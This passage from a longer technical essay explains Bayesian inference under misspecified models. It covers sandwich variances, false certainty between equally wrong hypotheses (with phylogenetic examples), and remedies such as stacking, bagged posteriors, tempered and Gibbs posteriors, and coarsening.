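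Sometimes the closest hypothesis answers the question even though it is wrong. In regression, the aim is often to learn how the average of one quantity depends on another, and the usual model also assumes that deviations from the average are normal. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who makes this assumption can still learn the right curve when the deviations aren't normal, given a suitable prior over curves. The model's error is in the distribution of the deviations, which the reasoner wasn't trying to learn.

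If the class contains only straight lines and the real relationship is curved, the best-fitting slope depends on the distribution of the inputs, as Buja and colleagues (2019) stress in *Models as Approximations*. Suppose y always equals x². If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the closest line has slope 1, and if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, it has slope 3. A reasoner that has converged on the first line will therefore forecast badly if the inputs shift to the second range, and more data from the first range would not have changed its slope.

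Statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) lists how to interpret the parameters of misspecified models among the things still to understand better.

### Acting on the closest value

A parameter may also have a meaning that doesn't depend on the model, such as the average effect of a training programme on wages. The closest value can then be wrong even if it gives the best available forecasts. Andrews and colleagues ask when a Bayesian should act on it anyway. They measure closeness by a weighted sum of squares rather than KL divergence, and suppose that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly, so any remaining uncertainty must come from misspecification.

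In a small example, four natural experiments put a programme's effect at 1, 2, 4 and 5 dollars an hour. Each estimate is the true effect plus an unknown bias. With equal weights, the value closest to the estimates is their average, 3. The squared gaps between the estimates and 3 add up to 10, a measure of misfit that economists call the J-statistic. Because the estimates disagree, some of them must be biased, but their disagreement can't be used to detect a bias that all four share. If they shared an upward bias of 2 dollars and their other biases averaged zero, the true effect would be 1 dollar, and the estimates would disagree just as much.

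Suppose a policymaker wants to set a subsidy equal to the true effect. They have no prior opinion about the effect but are certain that the biases are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The posterior for the effect is then centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. As the assumed biases shrink toward zero, the posterior concentrates on 3, and setting the subsidy at 3 is optimal. But biases that small could hardly have produced estimates ranging from 1 to 5. If the policymaker allows even a one-in-a-billion chance that the standard deviation of the biases is 2, the data favour this alternative so strongly that its posterior odds exceed 10²⁰⁰ to 1, and the posterior standard deviation of the effect rises from 0.05 to 1.

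Andrews and colleagues prove in general that, whenever the fit is imperfect, mixing even a little of any fixed prior that rules out no pattern of bias into the sequence of shrinking priors stops the posterior from concentrating. Concentration also requires the shrinking priors to have thin tails. Under a thin-tailed prior, a decision-maker who finds some misfit concludes that there is hardly any more, which leaves no room for a shared bias. Under a heavy-tailed prior such as Student's t, the decision-maker takes the visible misfit as a sign of more, and the posterior remains spread out.

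One proposed interval widens with the misfit. In the example, the 95% interval is 3 ± 2.9, and it would be 3 ± 5.8 if the estimates disagreed twice as much. A more familiar approach, which limits the total squared bias, gives a range that narrows as the misfit grows. With a limit of 44, the range of possible effects is also 3 ± 2.9, but doubling the disagreement shrinks it to 3 ± 1, because the visible bias then accounts for most of the limit.

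The new interval has the right coverage on average under every prior in the class studied, however large the biases are. This requires assuming that, after weighting, bias is equally likely in every direction. Four experiments that share a method probably also share a flaw, and for them the interval would be too narrow. The weights also determine which value counts as closest. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) shows that in large samples the J-statistic measures the range of estimates a researcher could obtain at a given standard error, and recommends reporting it more often.

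### The width of the posterior

Even if the closest value is the right target, the posterior can be too narrow or too wide to reflect how precisely the data locate it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extend the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to false models, where the posterior still becomes approximately normal. The posterior centres on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability, which approaches the closest value. But the posterior's spread generally differs from the estimate's spread across repeated samples. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the Bernstein–von Mises theorem's usual smoothness assumptions with conditions on the curvature of the prior and the log-likelihood.

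The reason takes only a few lines to derive for a single parameter θ. Let θ* be its closest value and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. For each observation, let s be the slope of the log-likelihood at θ*. Two averages under the true distribution matter:

- V is the average downward curvature of the log-likelihood at θ*, which measures how sharply the model penalises a wrong value.
- K is the average of s², which measures how much the slope varies from one observation to the next. The average of s itself is zero, because θ* minimises expected log loss.

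Near its peak, the log-likelihood of n observations is approximately a constant minus (n/2) · V · (θ − θ̂)². This is the logarithm of a normal curve, so with a smooth prior and many observations

posterior variance ≈ 1/(nV)

The actual variability of θ̂ depends on the slopes. At θ̂ the slopes add up to zero. Moving from θ* to θ̂ changes their sum by about −nV(θ̂ − θ*), so

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (sum of the slopes at θ*) / (nV)

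The sum of n independent slopes has variance nK. Dividing by (nV)² gives

variance of θ̂ ≈ K/(nV²) = (1/n) · V⁻¹ · K · V⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because K sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is true, K equals V and the sandwich variance reduces to the posterior variance, 1/(nV). K and V can differ when the model is false, and the posterior is too narrow whenever K is larger than V.

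Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the problem with a model that treats measurements as normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The log-likelihood of one measurement x is a constant minus (x − θ)²/2. Its slope is x − θ and its curvature is 1, so V = 1, and K is the true variance. If the true variance is 4, the sample average has a standard deviation of 2/√n, but the reasoner's 95% interval is the sample average ± 1.96/√n. The interval therefore reaches only 0.98 standard deviations to each side and contains the true mean about 67% of the time.

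More data make the interval shorter but no more reliable. It is ± 0.196 with 100 measurements and ± 0.0196 with 10,000, and in both cases it misses the mean in a third of samples. If the true variance were 100, the coverage would be about 16%. If it were 1/4, the coverage would be above 99.9%, and the interval would be twice as wide as necessary.

Wrongly assuming that observations are independent causes the same problem. Suppose a coin gives heads half the time but in streaks, switching sides on only 20% of tosses. A Bayesian who considers every possible bias but treats the tosses as independent will converge on the correct frequency of 0.5. Over a long run, though, the variance of the observed frequency is four times what it would be with independent tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the Bayesian's 95% interval is about ± 0.03, and it again contains the true frequency roughly 67% of the time.

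Intervals based on the sandwich variance correct the coverage in the normal example, and a version that allows for the streaks does the same for the coin. Buja and colleagues find that in regression these corrected standard errors can differ from the uncorrected ones by any amount, in either direction, and offer a diagnostic test for the difference. David Freedman, in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012), doubts that the correction is worth much. He argues that the usual standard errors are nearly right when the model is nearly right, and that the parameter of a seriously wrong model probably means nothing, except perhaps as a description of the data.

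The normal example falls between these cases. The assumed variance is wrong by a factor of four, but the mean keeps its ordinary meaning, so an accurate interval for it is useful. Correcting that interval does not improve forecasts of single measurements, though. Even if the mean is known exactly, the model's 95% interval for a new measurement, which extends 1.96 either side of the mean, will contain only about 67% of new measurements.

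## False certainty among equally wrong hypotheses

The convergence results assume that one hypothesis is closer to the truth than all the others. If two are tied for closest, one of them usually still gets nearly all the posterior probability, but which one depends on chance.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, and a reasoner divides its belief equally between heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Both hypotheses have a KL divergence of 0.0204 from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 against 0.4 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

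log odds on 0.6 = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5

The log odds therefore follow a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall by 0.405 at each toss. After n tosses, the gap between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of √n, so a gap of 100 is unremarkable after 10,000 tosses. Yet 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails give odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, in favour of 0.6.

A lead of 12 is enough to push the posterior above 0.99. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate how often such leads occur. One hypothesis or the other has a posterior above 0.99 in 73% of runs after 1,000 tosses, 91% after 10,000, and 99% after a million. Each hypothesis is the favourite half the time, so two laboratories that each tossed the coin 10,000 times would have a 42% chance of ending up more than 99% certain of opposite conclusions.

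The certainty doesn't last either. With probability 1, this kind of random walk passes any given height, and the same depth below zero, infinitely often. The posterior for 0.6 therefore keeps rising above 0.99 and falling below 0.01, though the reversals become rarer. The hypothesis that leads after 10,000 tosses has a 25% chance of being behind at 20,000 and a 40% chance at 100,000. A fixed learning rate below 1 slows these swings but doesn't end them. Prices in a market between two bettors, each sure of a different hypothesis, can swing in the same way.

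False certainty also worsens the forecasts, because the predictive probability of heads is near 0.4 or 0.6 on most tosses. Over 10,000 tosses, the Bayesian's total log loss is on average about 190 higher than that of someone who always forecasts 0.5. Even so, it never exceeds the total log loss of the better of the two hypotheses by more than ln 2.

A lead of 100 would be overwhelming evidence if one of the hypotheses had to be true. Under 0.6, the expected lead for heads is 2,000, with a standard deviation of 98, and under 0.4 tails should lead by as much. The observed lead is about 19 standard deviations from the lead expected under 0.6 and 21 from the one expected under 0.4. The posterior correctly reflects that 0.6 is the less implausible explanation, but a check of the kind Box proposed would reject both.

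### Near ties

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same problem for a long time. If 0.42 replaces 0.4 in the example, it becomes the closest hypothesis, and its posterior must eventually approach 1. Yet Yang and Zhu find that after 1,000 tosses the 0.6 hypothesis has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of runs. The frequency of this error stays above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611.

The error can arise when the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions, as 0.42 and 0.6 are. It doesn't occur with 0.4 and 0.42, although the log odds move toward 0.42 by the same average of 0.0074 nats per toss in both pairs. Each toss changes the likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.42 by nearly the same factor, so their log odds vary about nine times less from toss to toss than those of 0.42 against 0.6.

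Yang and Zhu extend the analysis to hypotheses with unknown parameters. Suppose a balance is accurate on average, and the reasoner compares two hypotheses, that it reads too low by some unknown amount and that it reads too high by some unknown amount. With enough data, the best-fitting bias under both hypotheses is close to zero, and they make almost the same predictions. The posterior still doesn't settle at one half. If the reasoner has the right variance for the measurement errors, the posterior is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Yang and Zhu call this behaviour bad but not very serious, because anyone who looks at the estimated bias will see that the two hypotheses agree. They reserve "ugly" for cases like the coins, where the hypotheses are equally wrong and still disagree after fitting. In those cases the posterior goes to 0 or 1, whether or not the hypotheses have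 unknown parameters.

### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in how biologists use DNA to infer how species are related. Each hypothesis combines a family tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. These models are simplifications, so every hypothesis is false even when its tree is right. Each position in the DNA sequence, called a site, counts as one observation.

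The first Bayesian phylogenetic analysis, of five species of great apes, used only 739 sites but gave its preferred tree a posterior probability of 0.9999. Posteriors of 100% later became so common that researchers often report only the lower ones. Some of this confidence must be misplaced, because analyses that use different models, or that use a gene and the protein it encodes, can strongly support conflicting trees.

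Biologists had met a simpler version of the puzzle in the star-tree paradox. They simulate DNA from a star tree, in which all the lineages split at the same moment, and compute posterior probabilities for the three trees in which the lineages split in pairs. The data contain no information favouring any of them, so most biologists would like each to end up with a third of the probability. Yang's *Fair-balance paradox, star-tree paradox, and Bayesian phylogenetics* (2007) confirmed that the paradox exists, using an approximation that works for arbitrarily large data sets.

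Yang and Zhu point out that earlier studies of the paradox analysed the data with the correct model of DNA change, which makes the paradox resemble the balance. They simulated a case more like the coins, with four species related by a star tree and sites that evolved at different rates, but the analysis wrongly assumed a single rate. They generated 1,000 data sets at each sequence length. One tree had a posterior above 99% in 8% of the data sets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

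In a further simulation one of the three trees was true, but only a very short branch distinguished it from a star.

| Sites | True tree's posterior below 1% | A wrong tree's posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Collecting ten times as much data, 10,000 sites instead of 1,000, made confident support for a wrong tree more than four times as common.

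These simulations show that near ties can produce false certainty about trees, but they don't establish that near ties are the cause in published studies. Yang and Zhu suggest only that near ties may be a major factor. A rival explanation is that sites do not evolve independently, so the models count the same evidence more than once, as in the streaky coin example. Yang and Zhu reply that the posteriors should then be most extreme for protein-coding genes, but they are more extreme for non-coding DNA.

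One proposed remedy is to give the star tree some prior probability, which is like adding a 0.5 coin to the list. Adding the coin would solve the coin problem, but adding the star tree would fail in the four-species simulation if the sequences were long enough. This is because the false model of DNA change fits best when the internal branch is slightly longer than zero, so the star tree is farther from the truth than the three trees it was meant to replace.

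### Averaging and blending

An equal blend of the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses forecasts the fair coin perfectly. The reasoner starts with this blend but abandons it, as with the 0.55 coin earlier. When the hypotheses are whole models, statisticians call forecasting with the predictive distribution Bayesian model averaging. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection" because it hedges over which single hypothesis generated all the data, although the usual name suggests a search for the best combination. Minka was responding to a comparison on benchmark data sets in which model averaging had done worse than methods that combine models.

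The difference is easy to see in the probability that each approach gives to a run with h heads and t tails:

averaging: ½ · 0.6ʰ · 0.4ᵗ + ½ · 0.4ʰ · 0.6ᵗ

blending: (½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.4)ʰ · (½ · 0.4 + ½ · 0.6)ᵗ = 0.5ʰ⁺ᵗ

Averaging assumes that one coin produced every toss, while blending amounts to picking a coin again before each toss. Blending gives 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails a probability about 10⁸⁰ times higher than averaging does. Bayes' rule cannot shift belief toward the blend, because the blend is not in the hypothesis class.

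The most direct solution is to add blends of the hypotheses to the set being considered. If the reasoner treats the blending weight as unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, its average excess loss over 10,000 tosses falls from about 190 to about 2.3. Yao and colleagues also prefer to build a larger model that contains the others when this is practical. It often isn't practical with complicated models, because the reasoner has to estimate the weights and all the models' parameters together. In their experiment with three regression models and at most 50 observations, the combined model took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and forecast less well.

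### Stacking

Stacking fits the models separately and then chooses the weights that would have given the best forecasts of data the models hadn't seen. The version that Yao and colleagues recommend works as follows:

1. Leave out one observation yᵢ, fit each model k to the rest, and record the probability pₖ(yᵢ) that it gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(yᵢ) ). This is the same as minimising the blend's total log loss on the held-out observations.
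4. Fit each model to all the data and average their forecasts with these weights.

The coin hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so stacking only has to weight them so that their combined forecast matches the observed frequency of heads. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, it gives the 0.6 hypothesis a weight of 0.525 and forecasts heads with probability 0.505. The weight settles as data accumulate because it depends on the frequency of heads, not on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails.

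In one of the paper's simulations, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates are normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 to 8. Model averaging converges on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking mixes several candidates and has a lower log loss except in very small samples. But it can't recover the true distribution, because mixing the distributions centred on 3 and 4 to get the right mean gives a variance of 1.24 rather than 1.

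Stacking also avoids two other weaknesses of model averaging. When the researchers added more copies of the candidate with mean 4, model averaging gave that candidate more weight and forecast worse, while stacking's forecasts stayed the same. Model averaging is also sensitive to how vague the priors are. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, widening the scale of its prior from 10 to 100 hardly changes the fitted model but divides the model's posterior odds by about 10. In a regression experiment where the true model was on the list, vague priors caused model averaging to select the wrong model even in large samples, while stacking selected the right one.

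Stacking is least reliable when data are scarce. With 100 tosses of the fair coin, the weight on 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and in about 6% of runs stacking puts all its weight on one hypothesis. Leaving out each observation in turn also means fitting every model n times. Yao and colleagues avoid most of this work by reweighting draws from a single fit, but they find the approximation poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. A weight of 0.525 on the 0.6 hypothesis is its share of the combined forecast, not the probability that it is true, so a biologist can't use such weights to determine which tree is right.

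Ordinary stacking gives each model one weight for all inputs. Bayesian hierarchical stacking, a later extension, lets the weights vary with the inputs, which helps if different models predict well for different inputs. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses it to combine three models that estimate the masses and radii of stars, with weights that change smoothly with a star's measured properties. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies stacking to lists of probability models generated from descriptions in ordinary language. Because it treats these lists as M-open, it replaces weights based on each model's posterior probability with stacking weights.

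### Bagged posteriors

Bagging keeps the question of which hypothesis is closest, but makes the answer less sensitive to the particular data set. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, describe the procedure:

1. From the N observations, draw M at random with replacement, so that the same observation can appear more than once.
2. Compute the ordinary posterior as if this resample were the real data.
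3. Repeat about 100 times and average the posteriors.

In resamples of the same size from the earlier 10,000 tosses, of which 5,050 were heads, heads lead tails by an average of 100, with a standard deviation of about 100, so heads are ahead in about 84% of resamples. The posterior probability of the 0.6 hypothesis is close to 0 or 1 in nearly every resample, so it averages about 0.84. The ordinary posterior probability differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

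Huggins and Miller prove that when two hypotheses are tied and the resample size M equals the sample size N, the bagged posterior is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 in long runs. One hypothesis or the other passes 0.99 in only about 2% of those runs. Smaller resamples bring the bagged posterior closer to one half, because the lead shrinks in proportion to M but its standard deviation only in proportion to √M. With resamples of 1,000 tosses, the bagged posterior in the example is about 0.62. They also prove that, for tied hypotheses, it converges to one half if M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N. They suggest M = N^0.95 as a default, and N^0.75 when the misspecification is probably severe and data are plentiful.

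Their theory also covers near ties, such as two hypotheses that put a fair coin's probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. It implies that after 1,000 tosses, the bagged posterior for 0.6, the worse hypothesis, exceeds 0.99 in fewer than 0.2% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the ordinary posterior.

They tested the method on DNA from 13 species of whale and a hippopotamus. For each of five models of how the sequences evolve, they found the set of trees that held 99% of the posterior, then measured how much the sets overlapped. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set overlapped with each of the others by at most 0.2%. With bagged posteriors, every pair of sets overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Results were similar when they split the DNA into halves. The ordinary posteriors often overlapped little or not at all, and most of the bagged ones overlapped by 21% to 56%.

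Overlap can also come from spreading belief over too many trees. Huggins and Miller checked for this by comparing the bagged posteriors with the ordinary posterior from the most flexible DNA model, whose 99% set contained just two trees. All the bagged posteriors except the one based on proteins gave both trees substantial probability. This makes excessive spreading less likely, but the true tree is unknown, so the test can show only that the conclusions are more reproducible.

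Bagging multiplies the computation by about 100, although the fits can run in parallel. If one of the hypotheses is true, the bagged posterior approaches certainty more slowly than necessary. The theory assumes independent observations, and resampling single tosses of a streaky coin would destroy the streaks. Bagging is also a poor substitute for stacking in forecasting. With full-size resamples, it removes about two thirds of the fair-coin Bayesian's excess log loss per toss, while stacking removes almost all of it.

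The same procedure widens posteriors that are too narrow. In the earlier example of measurements with variance 4 and a model that assumes variance 1, the bagged posterior for the mean has variance 5/n. The posterior within each resample contributes 1/n, and the differences between resamples contribute 4/n. The 95% interval then contains the true mean about 97% of the time, instead of 67%.

Recent work tries to reduce the computation that bagging requires. *Variational bagging* (2025) averages fast approximations to the posterior instead of exact posteriors. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) modifies a method that replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for simulating future observations. In a misspecified regression, the original method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 78.5% of the time. The bagged version starts each simulation from a resample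 of the data instead of the original data, which makes the intervals wide enough without requiring more simulations.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, do not use resampling. They record each hypothesis's log loss on every observation and treat these losses as data. The average difference between two hypotheses' losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences from the truth, and has an ordinary standard error. For the 10,000 tosses, the estimated advantage of the 0.6 hypothesis is 0.004 nats per toss, with a standard error of 0.004, so the data give no good reason to think it is closer to the truth. Bayes' rule multiplies this estimate by 10,000 to get log odds of 40.5, but does not account for the standard error of the total, which is also 40.5. Choi and colleagues then look for the simplest model whose divergence is within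 a chosen tolerance of the smallest. They recommend trying several tolerances, since how much accuracy to give up for simplicity depends on what the model is for.

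## Tempered posteriors and updating by loss

Stacking and bagging apply Bayes' rule in the usual way and then combine the results differently. Another group of repairs changes the rule itself, usually so that each observation counts for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

w(i | x) ∝ w(i) · p(x | i)^η

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. At η = 0 the reasoner keeps its prior whatever it observes, and as η grows very large, all belief moves to the hypothesis that best fits the data. Statisticians worried about misspecification usually choose a value between 0 and 1.

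### What the learning rate changes

In logarithms, tempering multiplies the evidence by η:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × log likelihood ratio

With η = 1/2, the twenty tosses in the three-coin example count as ten. After 10 heads, the posterior for the 0.5 coin is 0.54 instead of 0.74, and each of the others has 0.23 instead of 0.13. The log odds move in the same direction, only more slowly. For any fixed η above zero, the posterior therefore still converges to the closest hypothesis, and tempering doesn't help if that hypothesis is the wrong one for the question.

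The regret bound survives in a weaker form. Suppose the reasoner forecasts by averaging the hypotheses' ordinary forecasts with tempered weights. If wᵢ is the current weight on hypothesis i and qᵢ is the probability it gave to what happened, then for η between 0 and 1

(Σᵢ wᵢ · qᵢ)^η ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ · qᵢ^η

If we multiply these inequalities over all the rounds and keep one hypothesis's term, as in the original proof, we find that the regret against hypothesis i is at most ln(1/prior of i)/η. With three equally likely coins and η = 1/4, this bound is 4.4 instead of 1.1, and it still holds for any data.

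Tempering is most useful for correcting the width of a posterior. For a single parameter, the tempered posterior has a variance of about 1/(ηnV), where V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. The variance of the estimate across samples is the sandwich variance, K/(nV²). The two variances match when η = V/K. In the example where the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, this gives η = 1/4, which doubles the width of the 95% interval and raises its coverage from 67% to 95%.

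A single η cannot in general give every parameter's interval the right width. Suppose each observation is a pair of measurements, the model assumes that both have variance 1, and the true variances are 4 and 1. With η = 1/4, the 95% interval for the first mean has the right width, but the interval for the second is twice as wide as it should be and covers the mean 99.99% of the time. With η = 1, the second interval has the right width, but the first covers its mean only 67% of the time. Jewson describes methods that instead adjust the shape of the log-likelihood, which lets them match the sandwich variance for every parameter at once.

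Tempering also doesn't prevent false certainty between tied hypotheses. When a reasoner tosses a fair coin but considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, one hypothesis has a posterior above 0.99 after 10,000 tosses in 91% of runs. Tempering with η = 0.1 reduces that share to 26%, but after a million tosses it is back to 91%.

### Belief as the choice with the smallest loss

None of this explains why raising a likelihood to a power is a legitimate way to change one's beliefs. The best-known justification comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They replace the likelihood with a loss function, which measures how badly a parameter value θ fits an observation x, and argue from these premises:

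1. The reasoner wants to learn the value of θ that would have the smallest expected loss under the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. If the loss is |θ − x|, for example, this value is the median. The prior π is belief about this value, so no hypothesis has to be true.
2. Adopting a new belief distribution ν is a decision, and the reasoner should choose the ν with the smallest total loss given the prior and the data.
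3. The total is the sum of a loss for fitting the data badly and a loss for departing from the prior. The two add because the data are independent of the information behind the prior.
4. The loss for fitting the data badly is the average of loss(θ, x) over ν, as in the standard theory of expected utility.
5. Updating on one observation and then another must give the same belief as updating on both at once. Bissiri and colleagues call this coherence.

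Coherence, they show, forces the loss for departing from the prior to be a KL divergence. The reasoner should therefore choose the ν that minimises

Σ ν(θ) · loss(θ, x) + KL(ν‖π)

and the solution is

ν(θ) ∝ π(θ) · e^(−loss(θ, x))

To prove this, we write out the KL divergence and combine the two sums, which gives Σ ν(θ) · ln[ ν(θ) / (π(θ) · e^(−loss(θ, x))) ]. This equals the KL divergence from ν to the proposed solution plus a constant, so it is smallest when the two are equal.

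If the loss is log loss, e^(−loss) is the likelihood and the solution is Bayes' rule. In the three-coin example, after 10 heads in 20 tosses, a reasoner who kept its prior would have an average log loss of 15.03 and no penalty for moving away from the prior. One who put all its probability on the 0.5 coin would reduce the log loss to 13.86 but incur a penalty of ln 3, for a total of 14.96. The Bayesian posterior has the lowest possible total, 14.66, which is also the total log loss of the Bayesian's forecasts.

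This argument avoids Vassend's objection to Walker, that the prior concerned which hypothesis is closest while the likelihood concerned which is true. The data now enter through a loss, which doesn't need any hypothesis to have generated them. But some premises are open to question. Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations*, state the uniqueness result for a family called the g-divergences, among which only KL divergence is coherent. A reasoner who measured departure from the prior with a measure outside this family would need a further argument. The premise that losses add is also doubtful when one fault affects all the data, as in the coarsening example below.

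A larger difficulty is that the argument doesn't fix the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by 10 doesn't change the best value of θ, but it makes the posterior much narrower. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies squared error by 10,000. The general solution therefore needs a factor in front of the loss, which for log loss is η. Bissiri and colleagues hold that log loss already has the right scale, even if every hypothesis is false. Two of them, Holmes and Walker, changed their minds, and in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) they treat η as a free quantity whenever the model is misspecified.

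The scale matters because the result is supposed to be a belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) states that someone who updates this way must be prepared to offer bets at the posterior odds, like any other Bayesian. The premises alone don't determine whether those odds should be 2 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

### Losses other than log loss

A posterior built from a loss in this way is called a Gibbs posterior. It lets a reasoner learn about one quantity without modelling everything else. Bissiri and colleagues apply this to survival times for 918 patients with colon cancer and 15,608 genetic markers on one chromosome. A full Bayesian analysis would need a model of how the underlying risk of death changes over time, which the study was not trying to learn. Their loss uses only the order in which patients died. The resulting posterior gave strong evidence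 that one region of the chromosome is associated with survival.

The other main use is to limit the influence of outliers, which can be very large under log loss. A common replacement is the loss associated with the β-divergence, also called the density power divergence:

loss(θ, x) = −(1/β) · p(x | θ)^β + (1/(1 + β)) · ∫ p(z | θ)^(1+β) dz

The first term lowers the loss of a hypothesis that gave high probability to what happened. When that probability is close to zero, the term is close to zero too, so a single surprise can add only a limited amount to the loss. The integral penalises hypotheses that concentrate their probability too much, and it ensures that the true distribution has the smallest expected loss. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches log loss, apart from a constant.

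In the earlier example, errors recorded as 100 made up 1% of the measurements and moved the mean of the closest normal distribution from 0 to 1. With β = 0.5, an observation's pull on the mean is its distance from the mean multiplied by e^(−distance²/4). That factor is 0.37 at two standard deviations and 0.002 at five. At 100 it is effectively zero, so the closest distribution has mean 0.

If there are no errors, this protection makes the estimate's variance about 19% higher than with log loss. Without a scaling factor, the posterior is also too wide. Its variance is about 2.9/n, while the estimate's variance is only 1.2/n, so the reasoner would need a learning rate η of about 2.4. Here, a learning rate above 1 only corrects the units of the loss and is not a sign of overconfidence.

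Using the robust loss also changes the quantity being estimated. If the values of 100 are real, the average measurement is 1, and someone who needs the average should prefer log loss. For example, an insurer estimating flood damage would lose a lot of money by treating the rare large values as mistakes.

### Conditioning on data that are only nearly right

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep Bayes' rule but change what the reasoner conditions on. They imagine that one of the hypotheses generated an ideal data set that nobody saw, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of it. It would then be a mistake to condition on the ideal data being equal to the observed data. The reasoner should condition only on their being close:

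1. Measure closeness by the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the ideal ones, and suppose that it is less than some tolerance R.
2. Since nobody knows R, give it an exponential prior with mean 1/α. A large α means that the corruption is probably small.
3. Compute the posterior for the hypotheses given that the ideal data lie within the tolerance. This is the coarsened posterior.

The calculation would usually be hard, but the result is close to a tempered posterior with

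η = 1/(1 + n/α)

When n is much smaller than α, η is close to 1 and the reasoner is nearly an ordinary Bayesian. As n grows, η falls and gets closer to α/n. The data then count as ηn observations, which approaches α but never exceeds it.

In their coin example, experimenters put half their belief on the coin being fair and spread the other half evenly over every possible bias. They think recording errors could shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02. Near one half, the KL divergence is about twice the square of the shift, or 0.0008, so α is 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but errors produce 51,000 heads in 100,000 tosses. The ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about 5 in 10 million, while the coarsened posterior probability is 0.96. With 56,000 heads, a shift well beyond 0.02, the coarsened probability falls to 0.004.

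The coin example doesn't require a coarsened posterior, because the recording errors would be easy to model. Miller and Dunson intend the method for cases where the errors are too complicated to model. In one of their simulations, each value in a time series depends on the previous four, plus a small periodic disturbance that the models leave out. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary posterior strongly favours models that use many more than four previous values, because the extra values help to imitate the disturbance. The coarsened posterior puts most of its probability on the model that uses four, for any α between about 100 and 1,200.

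Because η keeps falling as data accumulate, coarsening can prevent the posterior from becoming confident in one of two equally wrong hypotheses, which a fixed η can't do. After a million tosses of a fair coin, a typical lead for heads is 1,000. With α = 1,250, that lead would give the 0.6 hypothesis a coarsened posterior probability of only 0.62 against the 0.4 hypothesis, and this probability would drift toward one half with more tosses.

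For the same reason, the reasoner stays uncertain about questions that more data would ordinarily settle. With α = 1,250, the standard deviation of its belief about a coin's heads probability never falls below about 0.014. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate, because collecting more data doesn't remove a corruption that affects all the data. They acknowledge that the posterior is too spread out if the data are cleaner than expected.

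Coarsening also violates the coherence premise. With α = 1,250, a reasoner who processes 2,500 tosses together treats them as about 833. One who processes them in two batches of 1,250, tempering each separately, treats them as 625 plus 625, or 1,250 in all. We should expect this discrepancy if the same faulty recording affected both batches. The second batch then provides no fresh evidence about the fault, and the losses from the two batches shouldn't simply add.

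### Estimating the learning rate

With coarsening, the analyst chooses η by judging how corrupt the data are. Other rules estimate η from the data, and their estimates can differ widely even in the simple normal example, where the right η for the mean is 1/4.

Holmes and Walker match information. They choose η so that the information a tempered update expects to gain from one real observation equals what Bayes' rule would expect to gain if the model were true. They measure information by the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. In the normal example this gives

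η² = (1 + s) / (4 + s)

where s is the average squared distance between the values the prior considers possible and the closest value. A prior concentrated on the right answer makes s zero and η one half. With a vague prior, s might be 100, and η is then 0.985. The interval would cover the true mean 68% of the time instead of 67%. The rule does so little because, under a vague prior, most of the measured information comes from the distance between the prior's values and the data, which is nearly the same whether or not the model has the right variance. In a test of their own, with a true variance of 5 and a prior variance of 100, Holmes and Walker report that the rule moves the posterior toward the correct one. By their formula, though, η would be about 0.98, when correcting the width requires 0.2.

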